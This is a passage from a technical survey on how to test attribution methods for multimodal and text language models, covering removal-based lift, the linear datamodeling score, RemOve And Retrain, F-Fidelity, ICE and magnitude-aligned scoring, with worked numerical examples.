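One can check the replay by running it on the unaltered input. Yan and colleagues generated responses by always taking the most probable token, so the replay should rank the same token first. It did at 97–98% of positions for MiniCPM-o 4.5, but at only 81–88% for Qwen2.5-Omni. They traced the mismatches to low-precision arithmetic during generation. Both terms of a drop come from replays, so these mismatches don't make the terms inconsistent with each other.

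### A worked case

Yan and colleagues ran the test on 196 questions about audio clips, hiding the 20% of each clip that OmniTrace ranked highest for Qwen2.5-Omni's response. The drop averaged 0.144 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Hiding random seconds instead gave a drop of 0.075, so the lift was 0.069.

Since $e^{-0.144} = 0.866$, a token kept on average 86.6% of its probability when the top-ranked seconds were silenced, compared with 92.8% when random seconds were. Silencing the top-ranked seconds therefore left each token on average 6.7% less likely than silencing random ones ($0.866 / 0.928 = 0.933$). This difference compounds over a response. With these average drops, a 50-token response becomes about 1,300 times less likely when the top-ranked seconds are silenced and about 43 times less likely when random seconds are, a difference of a factor of 31.

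Removing random seconds accounts for more than half of the raw drop here. Removing random text also lowers a model's score. In one comparison in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), removing the three top-ranked segments lowered the log-probability by 0.994 under the paper's own method and by 0.719 under ContextCite, while removing three random segments lowered it by 0.269. Subtracting the random drop doesn't change the order of the methods, but it raises the ratio between their drops from 1.4 to 1.6.

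Yan and colleagues computed the interval with the bootstrap. They drew 196 questions with replacement from the original 196, computed the mean lift, repeated this 1,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the means. For the audio case, the interval was 0.055 to 0.086. The lift was positive on 75% of the questions, so on a quarter of them random seconds mattered at least as much as the top-ranked ones.

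The random units also add noise. Yan and colleagues drew three random sets per question. A second run with new draws gave a lift of 0.077 instead of 0.069, although the drop for the top units was identical. This change of 0.008 is twice the difference they later found between OmniTrace and its trained variant on audio. A comparison of two methods should therefore use the same questions and the same random draws.

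### Keeping only the evidence, and testing single sentences

The same replay can measure other quantities if we change what it hides or subtracts. In the table, $\Delta_k$ is the drop for sentence $k$ alone, and $\text{top}_k$ is the set of units with the highest scores for that sentence.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | $\Delta(\text{top}) - \mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\text{random})$ | Did the response depend on these units more than on others? |
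| Keep gain | $\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\text{all but random}) - \Delta(\text{all but top})$ | Do these units alone preserve the response better than others would? |
| Sentence lift | $\Delta_k(\text{top}_k) - \mathbb{E}\,\Delta_k(\text{random})$ | Did this sentence depend on its units more than on others? |
| Sentence specificity | $\Delta_k(\text{top}_k) - \text{mean}_{j \ne k}\,\Delta_j(\text{top}_k)$ | Did this sentence depend on its units more than the other sentences did? |

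Suppose the model answers "Steam is rising from the kettle. Its whistle made her turn." Silencing the seconds of audio ranked highest for the second sentence lowers that sentence's log-probability by 0.30 per token and the first sentence's by 0.05. Silencing random seconds lowers the second sentence's by 0.10. The second sentence's lift is therefore 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10), and its specificity is 0.25 (0.30 − 0.05). If the first sentence's log-probability had also fallen by 0.30, the lift would be the same but the specificity would be zero. The map would then show what mattered to the response in general, and it would be wrong to present it as the evidence for one claim.

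Seconds of audio that sound related to a sentence are often not the ones the model used for that sentence in particular. Embedding similarity, one of Yan and colleagues' baselines, uses separate encoder models to find the units whose content most resembles a sentence. On audio, it had a sentence lift of 0.031 and a specificity of only 0.005, compared with 0.110 and 0.084 for OmniTrace.

Keep gain is harder to measure because measuring it requires hiding most of the input, which can make the response extremely unlikely. In one video question, keeping only the units selected by embedding similarity lowered the response's log-probability by 11 nats per token. That one case shifts the mean over 246 questions by 0.045, which is more than any method's video lift on that model at the standard budget. For Qwen2.5-Omni on video at the 20% budget, OmniTrace's keep gain was 0.010, with an interval from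 −0.002 to 0.021, so this test does not establish that its selected seconds preserve the response better than random ones.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers working on text classifiers use two older measures of the same kind. For a set $R$ of selected units,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid R).$$

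Comprehensiveness is the probability lost when the selected units are hidden, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the probability lost when only those units are kept, so a low value is good.

The log-probability of "The kettle" was −0.4 with frames and sound, −1.0 with frames alone and −0.8 with sound alone, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.37 and 0.45. If the explanation selects the sound, its comprehensiveness is 0.67 − 0.37 = 0.30 and its sufficiency is 0.67 − 0.45 = 0.22. On the log scale, the drops are 0.6 and 0.4.

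Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selection is hidden, and sufficiency is the drop in the keep test. Neither subtracts a random control, so if hiding any part of an input lowers the probability sharply, every selection gets high comprehensiveness. Lift and keep gain correct for this.

### Deletion and insertion curves

All these measures depend on how many units are hidden. A deletion curve removes the need to choose that number. It records the model's score after each step as the units are hidden one at a time, most important first. An insertion curve starts with everything hidden and records the score as the units are restored in the same order. Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. A good ranking has a small deletion area, because the score drops early, and a large insertion area, because the score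 recovers early.

Take an input of four units, with scores scaled so that the full input gets 1.

| Units hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Least important first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The deletion area is 0.36 for the first row and 0.74 for the second. The second row, read from right to left, is the insertion curve of the good ranking. For example, restoring the most important unit leaves the other three hidden, which gives 0.7. The good ranking's insertion area is therefore also 0.74. The insertion area of a ranking equals the deletion area of the reversed ranking, as long as both tests use the same placeholders. For random rankings the two areas are equal on average, so the gap between them is a convenient sign of whether a ranking contains any information.

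Yuan and colleagues used these areas to test VTrace, their method for tracing indirect paths through a model's reasoning. They kept one response fixed per question and scored it by the normalised geometric mean of its token probabilities, $e^{\ell}$. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, and with image and text tokens ranked together, VTrace had an insertion area of 0.647 and a deletion area of 0.178, compared with 0.574 and 0.241 for the strongest earlier method. ReAGent, which estimates importance by repeatedly replacing groups of tokens, had areas of 0.382 and 0.345, so inserting tokens in its ranked order gave only a slightly larger area than inserting them in reverse order.

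When the test removed only image tokens, VTrace's deletion area on the same benchmark was 0.311. The question and answer options stayed in place and supported the response, so the curve could not fall as far. The result therefore doesn't mean that VTrace ranked the image tokens badly. Areas are comparable only between methods that rank the same tokens.

Yuan and colleagues also switched off parts of VTrace. In the joint test, removing the indirect paths lowered the average insertion area from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the step that rescales image and text scores lowered it only to 0.602. The rescaling step could have given VTrace an unfair advantage, because it measures drops from masking whole modalities and the test also measures drops, but its effect was small. The test replays whatever the model wrote, so it also works on incorrect answers, and VTrace's joint deletion areas were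 almost the same for correct and incorrect answers (0.171 and 0.176).

Lift compares these curves at a single budget. If a curve starts at 1, its height at a given budget is $e^{-\Delta}$. In the audio case, this is 0.866 for the ranked units and 0.928 for random ones. The lift is the logarithm of their ratio, $\ln(0.928/0.866) = 0.069$. The area averages over all budgets, including ones that hide nearly everything, so lift may matter more to someone who will only look at the top few seconds.

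### Predicting the effect of any removal

Lift and the areas use only the order of the units. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also tests the scores themselves. One hides many random sets of units, measures how probable the response is each time, and predicts each result by adding up the scores of the units that stayed visible. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements:

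$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v_i)\}_{i=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_j s_j v_{ij}\Big\}_{i=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is visible in the $i$-th trial and 0 if not, $s_j$ is its score, $f(v_i)$ is the probability of the response, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation. Spearman's correlation depends only on ranks, so log-probabilities would give the same result. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), the drop from hiding the top units tests whether those units contribute most, while the LDS tests whether the scores predict the relative effects of different removals.

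Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example where such sums work well. A model used a text of 98 sentences to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. When the researchers removed sentences at random, the probability of the response formed four clusters, depending on which of two particular sentences remained. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a sum of scores could predict all four clusters.

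Adding up individual scores doesn't reliably predict the effect of a set of units when the units interact. Suppose an answer needs one of two frames and also one of two sounds. All four units are equally important and get equal scores, so any two have the same sum, even though a frame and a sound are enough for the answer and two frames are not. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that functions which behave differently on sets can have the same individual scores. A low LDS may therefore reflect interactions that no list of scores could express, rather than a mistake in the ranking.

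### Why random scores reach 0.3

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, random scores got an LDS of about 0.3 on all four models, although one would expect a correlation of about zero. Kang and colleagues do not explain this. The likely reason is that the random scores were all positive and the number of hidden regions varied. Hiding more regions usually makes the response less likely, and it also lowers the sum of the visible regions' scores when all scores are positive. So the sum partly reflects how much is still visible, even if the scores contain no information about which regions matter.

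The kitchen example shows this. The log-probability is lowest with neither modality, higher with the frames alone, higher still with the sound alone, and highest with both. The Shapley values, 1.2 for the frames and 1.4 for the sound, rank these four cases correctly, so their LDS is 1. Swapping the two values ranks the modalities in the wrong order but lowers the LDS only to 0.8, because the case with neither modality still ranks lowest and the case with both still ranks highest.

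One can also estimate the size of the effect. If each region is visible with probability one half, independently of the others, and the effects $e_k$ of the regions add up, then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predictions and measurements is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k s_k e_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2\,\sum_k e_k^2}}.$$

For random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, $r$ is about 0.87 times the ratio of the mean effect to the root-mean-square effect. If six of 50 regions matter equally and the rest not at all, the ratio is $\sqrt{6/50} = 0.35$ and $r$ is about 0.30. With one important region, $r$ would be 0.12, and with 50 equally important ones, 0.87. Spearman's correlation is usually close to these values. Kang and colleagues' training code hides each region with probability one half, which fits this explanation, and a few important regions per image would be enough to produce the number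 they found.

The usable part of the LDS scale therefore starts near 0.3, the score for random attributions. On Qwen3-VL, plain attention had an LDS of 0.40 and vStream 0.72. Attention's gain over the random score of 0.31 was 0.09, about a fifth of vStream's gain of 0.41, although its raw LDS was more than half of vStream's. This correction is rough, because a method that also gives negative scores, or a few very large ones, would get a different LDS by chance. A better control would shuffle each method's own scores among the regions.

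Hiding the same number of units in every trial would remove the floor. In the kitchen example, this leaves only the two cases with one modality visible, and the swapped scores get −1 instead of 0.8. The LDS comes from research on training data, where it measures how well scores predict what a model would do after training on part of its data. A fixed size is standard there. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) defines the LDS with subsets that all contain the same fraction of the data. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) does the same, and also derives corrections for the randomness of training, which a replay avoids because it involves no retraining. The versions of the LDS for inputs do not keep the fixed size, and ContextCite and AT2 both draw random subsets of every size.

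### How OmniTrace performed

Yan and colleagues tested OmniTrace on three models: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and the larger Qwen3-Omni-30B. The questions covered silent video, audio, and documents containing text passages and images. The main results are for a budget of 20% of the duration, or two of a document's 15 quotes. In all nine combinations of model and modality, the lift was positive and its interval excluded zero.

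They also measured the baselines for two of the models. Leave-one-out and ContextCite hid units behind the same placeholders that the test used. The table gives the lift in nats per token.

| Method | Extra passes | Qwen2.5: video | Qwen2.5: audio | Qwen2.5: documents | MiniCPM-o: video | MiniCPM-o: audio | MiniCPM-o: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.216 | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.248 |
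| Leave-one-out | 16–41 | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.037 | 0.189 | 0.451 |
| ContextCite | 28–33 | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.389 | 0.050 | 0.193 | 0.453 |
| OmniTrace | 0 | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.105 |
| OmniTrace-trained | 0 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.374 | 0.067 | 0.169 | 0.432 |

On Qwen2.5-Omni, OmniTrace reached 96% of leave-one-out's lift on video, 77% on audio and 95% on documents, without any extra pass. The video figure is less impressive than it looks because the lift was only 0.016. Neighbouring seconds show much the same thing, so hiding the selected seconds made tokens only 1.6% less likely than hiding random ones did. When lifts are this small, methods of different quality can score similarly. At a budget of 10%, OmniTrace's lift on video was half of leave-one-out's, and for single sentences it was about 60%.

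The result also depends on the model. Yan and colleagues chose OmniTrace's settings on Qwen2.5-Omni. On MiniCPM-o's documents, the same settings reached only 23% of leave-one-out's lift and less than half of embedding similarity's, even though embedding similarity doesn't look inside the model. Fitting a weight for each attention head raised OmniTrace to 96% of leave-one-out's lift, since most of this model's useful heads lie outside the late layers. A user with a new model could not know this in advance, and finding out requires the kind of perturbation runs that a single-pass method is supposed to avoid.

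Leave-one-out is a demanding reference, but other methods can beat it. When the test hides one unit, leave-one-out gives the largest possible drop because it has measured that drop for every unit. When the test hides several units, it can miss the largest drop because it underrates seconds that repeat each other. On MiniCPM-o's videos, OmniTrace-trained had 1.8 times the lift of leave-one-out. For Qwen3-Omni, Yan and colleagues report lifts of 0.033 on video, 0.112 on audio and 0.316 on documents, but no leave-one-out result for comparison.

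They also tested a method that takes less computation, asking the model to cite the times or quotes it used. Qwen2.5-Omni gave a valid citation in 82% of its document responses but only 38% of its audio and 31% of its video responses. Of the 120 audio responses that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. When the model did give a valid citation, hiding the units OmniTrace selected had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the same number of cited units on audio and 1.7 times on documents, with no clear difference on video. Asking for citations also changed the answers, and accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%. For MiniCPM-o, however, hiding the quotes and video seconds it cited had a larger effect than hiding the ones OmniTrace selected.

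### How vStream performed

Kang and colleagues tested vStream on four models that reason at length about images, with questions about mathematics, science, documents, code and everyday scenes. They report the LDS and the drop from hiding the five top-ranked regions. They sum the effect on a reasoning step over its tokens instead of averaging it, so these drops are not comparable with Yan and colleagues'. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. InputGrad uses gradients, AttnLRP is a form of relevance propagation, and TAM is the activation-map method of Li and colleagues.

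| Method | LDS | LDS minus random | Drop, top 5 regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| InputGrad | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

vStream was about as accurate as the best slower methods and up to 117 times as fast. Kang and colleagues also compared it with feature ablation, which hides regions and measures the effects directly. Averaged over all models and tasks, ablation had an LDS of 0.72 and a drop of 1.02, against 0.70 and 1.00 for vStream, but it took 150 milliseconds per token instead of 2.1. The image model that divides the picture into regions adds about 45 milliseconds per image.

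The results for TAM and AttnLRP show why it helps to report both metrics. AttnLRP had the higher LDS, so it was slightly better at predicting the effects of removals in general, while TAM had the larger drop, so it was better at finding the five regions that mattered most. Neither method was trained on ablations. The test favours vStream, which was trained on ablations that blocked attention to regions in the same way as the test. It also favours OmniTrace-trained, whose training used the same placeholders as the test.

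Learned weights can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. When Kang and colleagues trained vStream only on mathematics and tested it on documents, its LDS was 0.54, compared with 0.70 after training on documents. That is 77% of the score, but only 58% of the gain over random. The drop from hiding the top five regions was 0.48 instead of 0.78. Training on a mixture of all five kinds of question raised the LDS on documents to 0.74 and the drop to 1.09. Yan and colleagues always scored a question with weights fitted on other questions from the same dataset, so the 96% for MiniCPM-o on documents may not carry over to other kinds of document.

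## How the choice of replacement and budget distorts the test

Hiding part of an input removes information, but it also adds replacement content and can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Any of these changes can lower the log-probability, and the size of the drop depends on how much the test hides. A removal test can therefore give a poor ranking too high a score or a good one too low a score.

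### Damage from the placeholder

Yan and colleagues hid a passage of text either by putting blank tokens in its place or by replacing the vector of every token in it with the same average vector. Hiding one random passage behind blank tokens lowered the response's log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, so a response token kept 97% of its probability on average. With average vectors, the loss was 1.70 nats per token whichever passage they hid, and a response token kept only 18%. The passages contain different information, so a loss that hardly depends on the passage must come from the replacement, a long run of identical vectors that is far from any text the model has read.

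Subtracting the drop for random units removes this damage only if the damage is the same whichever units are hidden and simply adds to the effect of the lost evidence. If the evidence in one passage is worth 0.3 nats and the damage varies by 10% from passage to passage, that variation is 0.17 nats, more than half the effect the test is meant to detect.

The same two replacements hardly differed on video and audio. At the 20% budget, OmniTrace's lift on Qwen2.5-Omni video was 0.016 with black frames and 0.014 with average vectors. On audio, it was 0.069 with silence and 0.078 with average vectors. The intervals for most differences between the two replacements included zero. A placeholder that is harmless in one modality can ruin the test in another, so it needs a separate check in each. A large drop when random units are replaced is the warning sign. A small drop does not prove that the placeholder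 is neutral, because a model can treat silence as a fact about the scene. This problem affects MALT's experiments with muted clips.

### Retraining the model on damaged inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) met this problem earlier with image classifiers. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and most of the first network's loss of accuracy came from their unfamiliar appearance.

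One remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A good ranking should make the accuracy fall sharply. By this measure, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues needed 1,350 training runs to test 18 ways of estimating importance at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five networks for each combination. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared only eight methods, with three runs at each of five levels, and still had to leave out ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. Retraining a language model with billions of parameters once per ranking is not feasible.

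ROAR also changes what the test measures, since the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own artificial example shows why it matters. They generated data with 16 features, four of which carried the signal, and ranked the other 12 first, which they considered the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. However, all 16 features contained a shared source of noise, and a linear model trained on them does best by using the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model therefore did depend on those 12 features, although retraining showed that the data contained enough information to recover the answer without them.

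Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring heatmaps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under ROAD, a variant of ROAR that changes how pixels are removed, blurring improved the scores in 78 of 81. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, these improvements cannot come from added information about the model.

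The likely reason is the shape of the removed region, since blurred maps select blocks of pixels. When they removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network still reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when they removed half as a single random rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the network. However, a network can often fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, which it can't do for a large block.

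The same bias could affect the replay test, which compares the top-ranked units with an equal number of random ones but does not match their arrangement. Suppose a map of the kitchen clip selects the four seconds from 12 to 16. Four random seconds will usually be spread out, and each will have visible neighbours that show much the same scene. The selected seconds could have a positive lift just because they are adjacent. A fairer control would hide a random run of four consecutive seconds.

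### Fine-tuning once on random gaps

A further weakness of ROAR is that the pattern of missing pixels can itself reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird and the test blanks out that outline, the retrained network can learn to recognise the silhouette. To avoid this, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model once, on inputs with random gaps unrelated to any explanation, and uses that model to evaluate every explanation method.

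The test then stays within the range of damage that the model has practised on. If fine-tuning hid up to a share $\beta$ of the $n$ units, the test never hides more than $\beta n$. From the $s$ top-ranked units it removes a random fraction

$$\alpha = \min\Big(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the researcher would like to remove. For the 40 units of the kitchen clip with $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is four units. If an explanation selects 20 units and $\alpha_0$ is one half, the test removes four of them instead of ten.

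Checking whether a test ranks explanations correctly requires explanations whose order is known. Zheng and colleagues created these by replacing growing shares of an established method's map with noise, assuming that more noise makes a worse map. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, they started from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap, and removed the top-ranked pixels. A score of −1 means that the test recovers the known order, and +1 means that it reverses it. Ordinary removal scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both ranked the noisiest maps near the top, while F-Fidelity scored −0.60. When the tests kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, all of them recovered the order perfectly. On two text datasets, removal without fine-tuning did about as well as F-Fidelity at individual budgets. The benefit of fine-tuning therefore depends on the data and on whether the test removes or keeps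 the top-ranked features.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object in *ICE* that F-Fidelity tests whether an explanation would be faithful to a model that had learned to cope with gaps in its input, while an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful to the original model, which is the one users have. They leave the model unchanged and vary how parts of the input are hidden.

### Two ways of hiding, two verdicts

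ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) tests explanations of text classifications. It keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and either deletes the others or replaces them with tokens drawn from other examples, which preserves the length of the text. The second operation, retrieval infill, excludes words that would give away a label. ICE measures how much of the prediction survives:

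$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score when only the tokens $r$ remain intact, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for an empty text. ICE then repeats the measurement with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance gets about 50%.

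In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Delete the other words | Replace the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the selected words intact | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share of the prediction preserved | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

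The same two words look like strong evidence in one column and modest evidence in the other. With only 50 random draws, a single example also provides limited evidence. ICE computes the p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance, by adding one to the number of random sets that do at least as well and dividing by 51. At a win rate of 92%, four random sets do at least as well, so the p-value is 5/51, or 0.098, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. ICE's main results therefore use 500 examples per dataset.

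Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. They counted a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, attention passed this threshold with either deletion or infill, but not both. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it was 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill.

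Neither operation is consistently stricter. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, though the median gap was only 1.7 percentage points. On long film reviews, infill gave higher win rates for most models. Llama 3.2, for example, scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill. Deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves a very unnatural text, but infill is also flawed because the borrowed words can introduce new clues.

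Some operations are unsuitable. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words with a special "unknown" or padding token in GPT-2, an older language model, instead of deleting them, the win rate of attention on short film reviews fell from 59.8% to about 13%. The model's output had broken down under these tokens, so the lower rate is not evidence that attention is much worse than random.

The random draws matter as much as the second operation. With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%. A few of these were very close to chance, at 49.4% or 49.6%, but gradients on e-SNLI with GPT-2 reached only 29.5%. In a separate test on steps of written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE with plain comprehensiveness, which has no random control. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on news topics, comprehensiveness was 0.96 out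 of 1 because removing almost anything destroyed the prediction, but the win rate was 36%.

They advise reporting at least two operations, comparing each with random sets, and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. All these experiments used text models, so the 44-point gap is weak evidence of the size of the effect for video or sound. The advice is easy to apply to both, though. For example, one could replace the whistle in the kitchen clip with silence, and then with one second of sound from another recording.

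### How much to hide

A test can also go wrong by hiding too much. At a budget of 100%, the top-ranked units and the random units are the same set, so the lift is zero for every method. The two sets already overlap well below that budget. At 50%, a random set contains on average half of the top-ranked units. Yan and colleagues' results for OmniTrace on audio with MiniCPM-o 4.5 show this effect.

| Share of the clip hidden | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
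|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, top-ranked seconds | 0.204 | 0.272 | 0.307 | 0.370 |
| Drop, random seconds | 0.102 | 0.129 | 0.172 | 0.273 |
| Lift | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.097 |

Replacing the top-ranked seconds causes most of its damage at small budgets, and the damage from replacing random seconds catches up as the budget grows. On video, the lift was still rising at a 50% budget for all three models, so saturation does not always begin at the same budget.

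The budget can change which method scores higher. On MiniCPM-o's videos, OmniTrace had 27% of leave-one-out's lift at the 10% budget, 65% at 20%, 147% at 30% and 194% at 50%. Reporting only one budget could therefore make OmniTrace look far worse than leave-one-out or nearly twice as good. ICE's win rates also vary with the budget. For GPT-2 on German texts, attention's win rate rose from 47.2% when the test kept a tenth of the tokens to 66.6% when it kept half.

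Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, argue for small budgets. For a slight change $\delta$ to an image $I$, the model's score $s$ changes almost linearly:

$$s(I + \delta) \approx s(I) + \langle \nabla s(I), \delta \rangle.$$

With larger masks, the result starts to depend mainly on how unnatural the image looks and on the score levelling off. The formula motivates the use of small masks but doesn't strictly apply, because blanking out a tenth of an image is not a slight change. The paper's results do show the score levelling off, however. Its method, ERCR, averages token activation maps from three sizes of the same image and subtracts patterns shared with earlier words. The paper compares ERCR with TAM on Qwen2-VL-2B by restoring top-ranked regions to a blanked-out image and measuring the gain in log-probability.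 ERCR led by 0.209 at 10%, 0.129 at 20% and 0.033 at 30%. By 30%, both methods had restored enough of the object for the model to name it, so their scores barely differed. In the deletion test, the lead shrank much less, with values of 0.263, 0.298 and 0.221.

When the budget is very small, the result can depend on a single choice. For example, a 10% budget on a ten-second clip covers only one second. It is safer to fix two or three small budgets before seeing any results and to report all of them.

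F-Fidelity can be used to estimate how many units matter. Suppose four of the kitchen clip's 40 units matter equally, the others don't matter at all, and the explanation ranks these four first. The test removes half of the selected units, up to the limit of four. With four units selected, it removes two, and both matter. With eight selected, it removes four, of which two matter on average. With 20 selected, it still removes only four, of which 0.8 matter on average. The measured effect therefore rises until the selection reaches the true size of four, stays level up to eight and then falls. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for idealised data in which units fall into tiers of importance. The result requires a ranking that is already correct, so the method can estimate the size of an explanation but not its quality.

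### Dense maps and the amount of information kept

Some tests use the explanation's own scores to set the budget, which is how much of the input to hide. Soft-NS, for example, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. A dense map, with fairly high scores everywhere, therefore keeps more words than a sparse one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured this difference on film reviews with a Llama model.

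| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own combination of gradients and attention. This happened because the random scores left ten times as many words in place as Value Zeroing did.

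Their correction raises all the scores of a map to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, a map of four words with scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 keeps 1.8 words on average, while a sparser map with scores 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06 keeps 1.16. Squaring the first map's scores gives 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which also add up to 1.16, so both maps now keep the same amount of text on average. Squaring doesn't change how the map ranks the words. Repeating this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the result.

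After the correction, random scores came last in the keep test, with an average area of 0.427 on Llama, while the other methods had between 0.459 and 0.505. The correction worked less well in the removal test, where random scores averaged 0.779, slightly above attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent. Huang and Chan conclude that density alone is not enough for a high score under the corrected measures, since random maps are the most evenly spread. The removal results support this less strongly than the keep results do. As with ICE, the experiments covered only text models.

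Dense maps are at a disadvantage in tests that use only the order of the units. A little noise can reorder three words with scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, but not words with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Huang and Chan give this as the reason why their dense maps did worse than most others in insertion tests. When they used ordinary attention weights in Grad-ELLM, which make the map sparser, its average insertion area on Llama improved from 0.175 to 0.158 (lower is better in their version of the test). The penalty is partly fair, because swapping words that matter equally doesn't change the result. A dense map does worse only where it gives nearly equal scores to words with different effects.

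### Scoring the sizes as well as the order

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the areas under their curves unchanged, even if it makes irrelevant regions look important. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two curves. The first is the ordinary insertion curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second shows the restored units' share of the map's total score. If the scores are proportional to the effects of restoring the units, the curves coincide. The magnitude-aligned score (MAS) is the area under the insertion curve minus the area between the two curves.

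An insertion curve for four units that rises from 0 to 0.67, 0.78, 0.89 and 1 has an area of 0.71. Attribution scores of 6, 1, 1 and 1 match it exactly, because the first unit holds 6/9 of the total and each of the others adds 1/9. Adding 3 to every score gives 9, 4, 4 and 4, which keeps the order the same but changes the cumulative shares to 0.43, 0.62, 0.81 and 1. The area between the insertion curve and the curve of cumulative shares is now 0.12, so the MAS falls from 0.71 to 0.59.

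In an example from Walker and colleagues, two heatmaps for a photograph of a warplane had insertion areas of 0.992 and 0.975. The first map had noise all over the background, and its penalty was 0.183, compared with 0.067 for the second. Subtracting the penalties gave final scores of 0.809 and 0.908, so the cleaner map scored higher.

MAS was designed for image classifiers, and it treats the rise in the model's score when a unit is restored as that unit's effect. This fails when units interact. If either the steam or the whistle is enough for the model to answer "The kettle", restoring the first raises the score almost to its maximum, and restoring the second adds little. MAS then penalizes a map that gives both the same attribution, although the map describes their roles correctly. MAS is most informative when units' effects are roughly additive.

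### When the method and the test share a hiding operation

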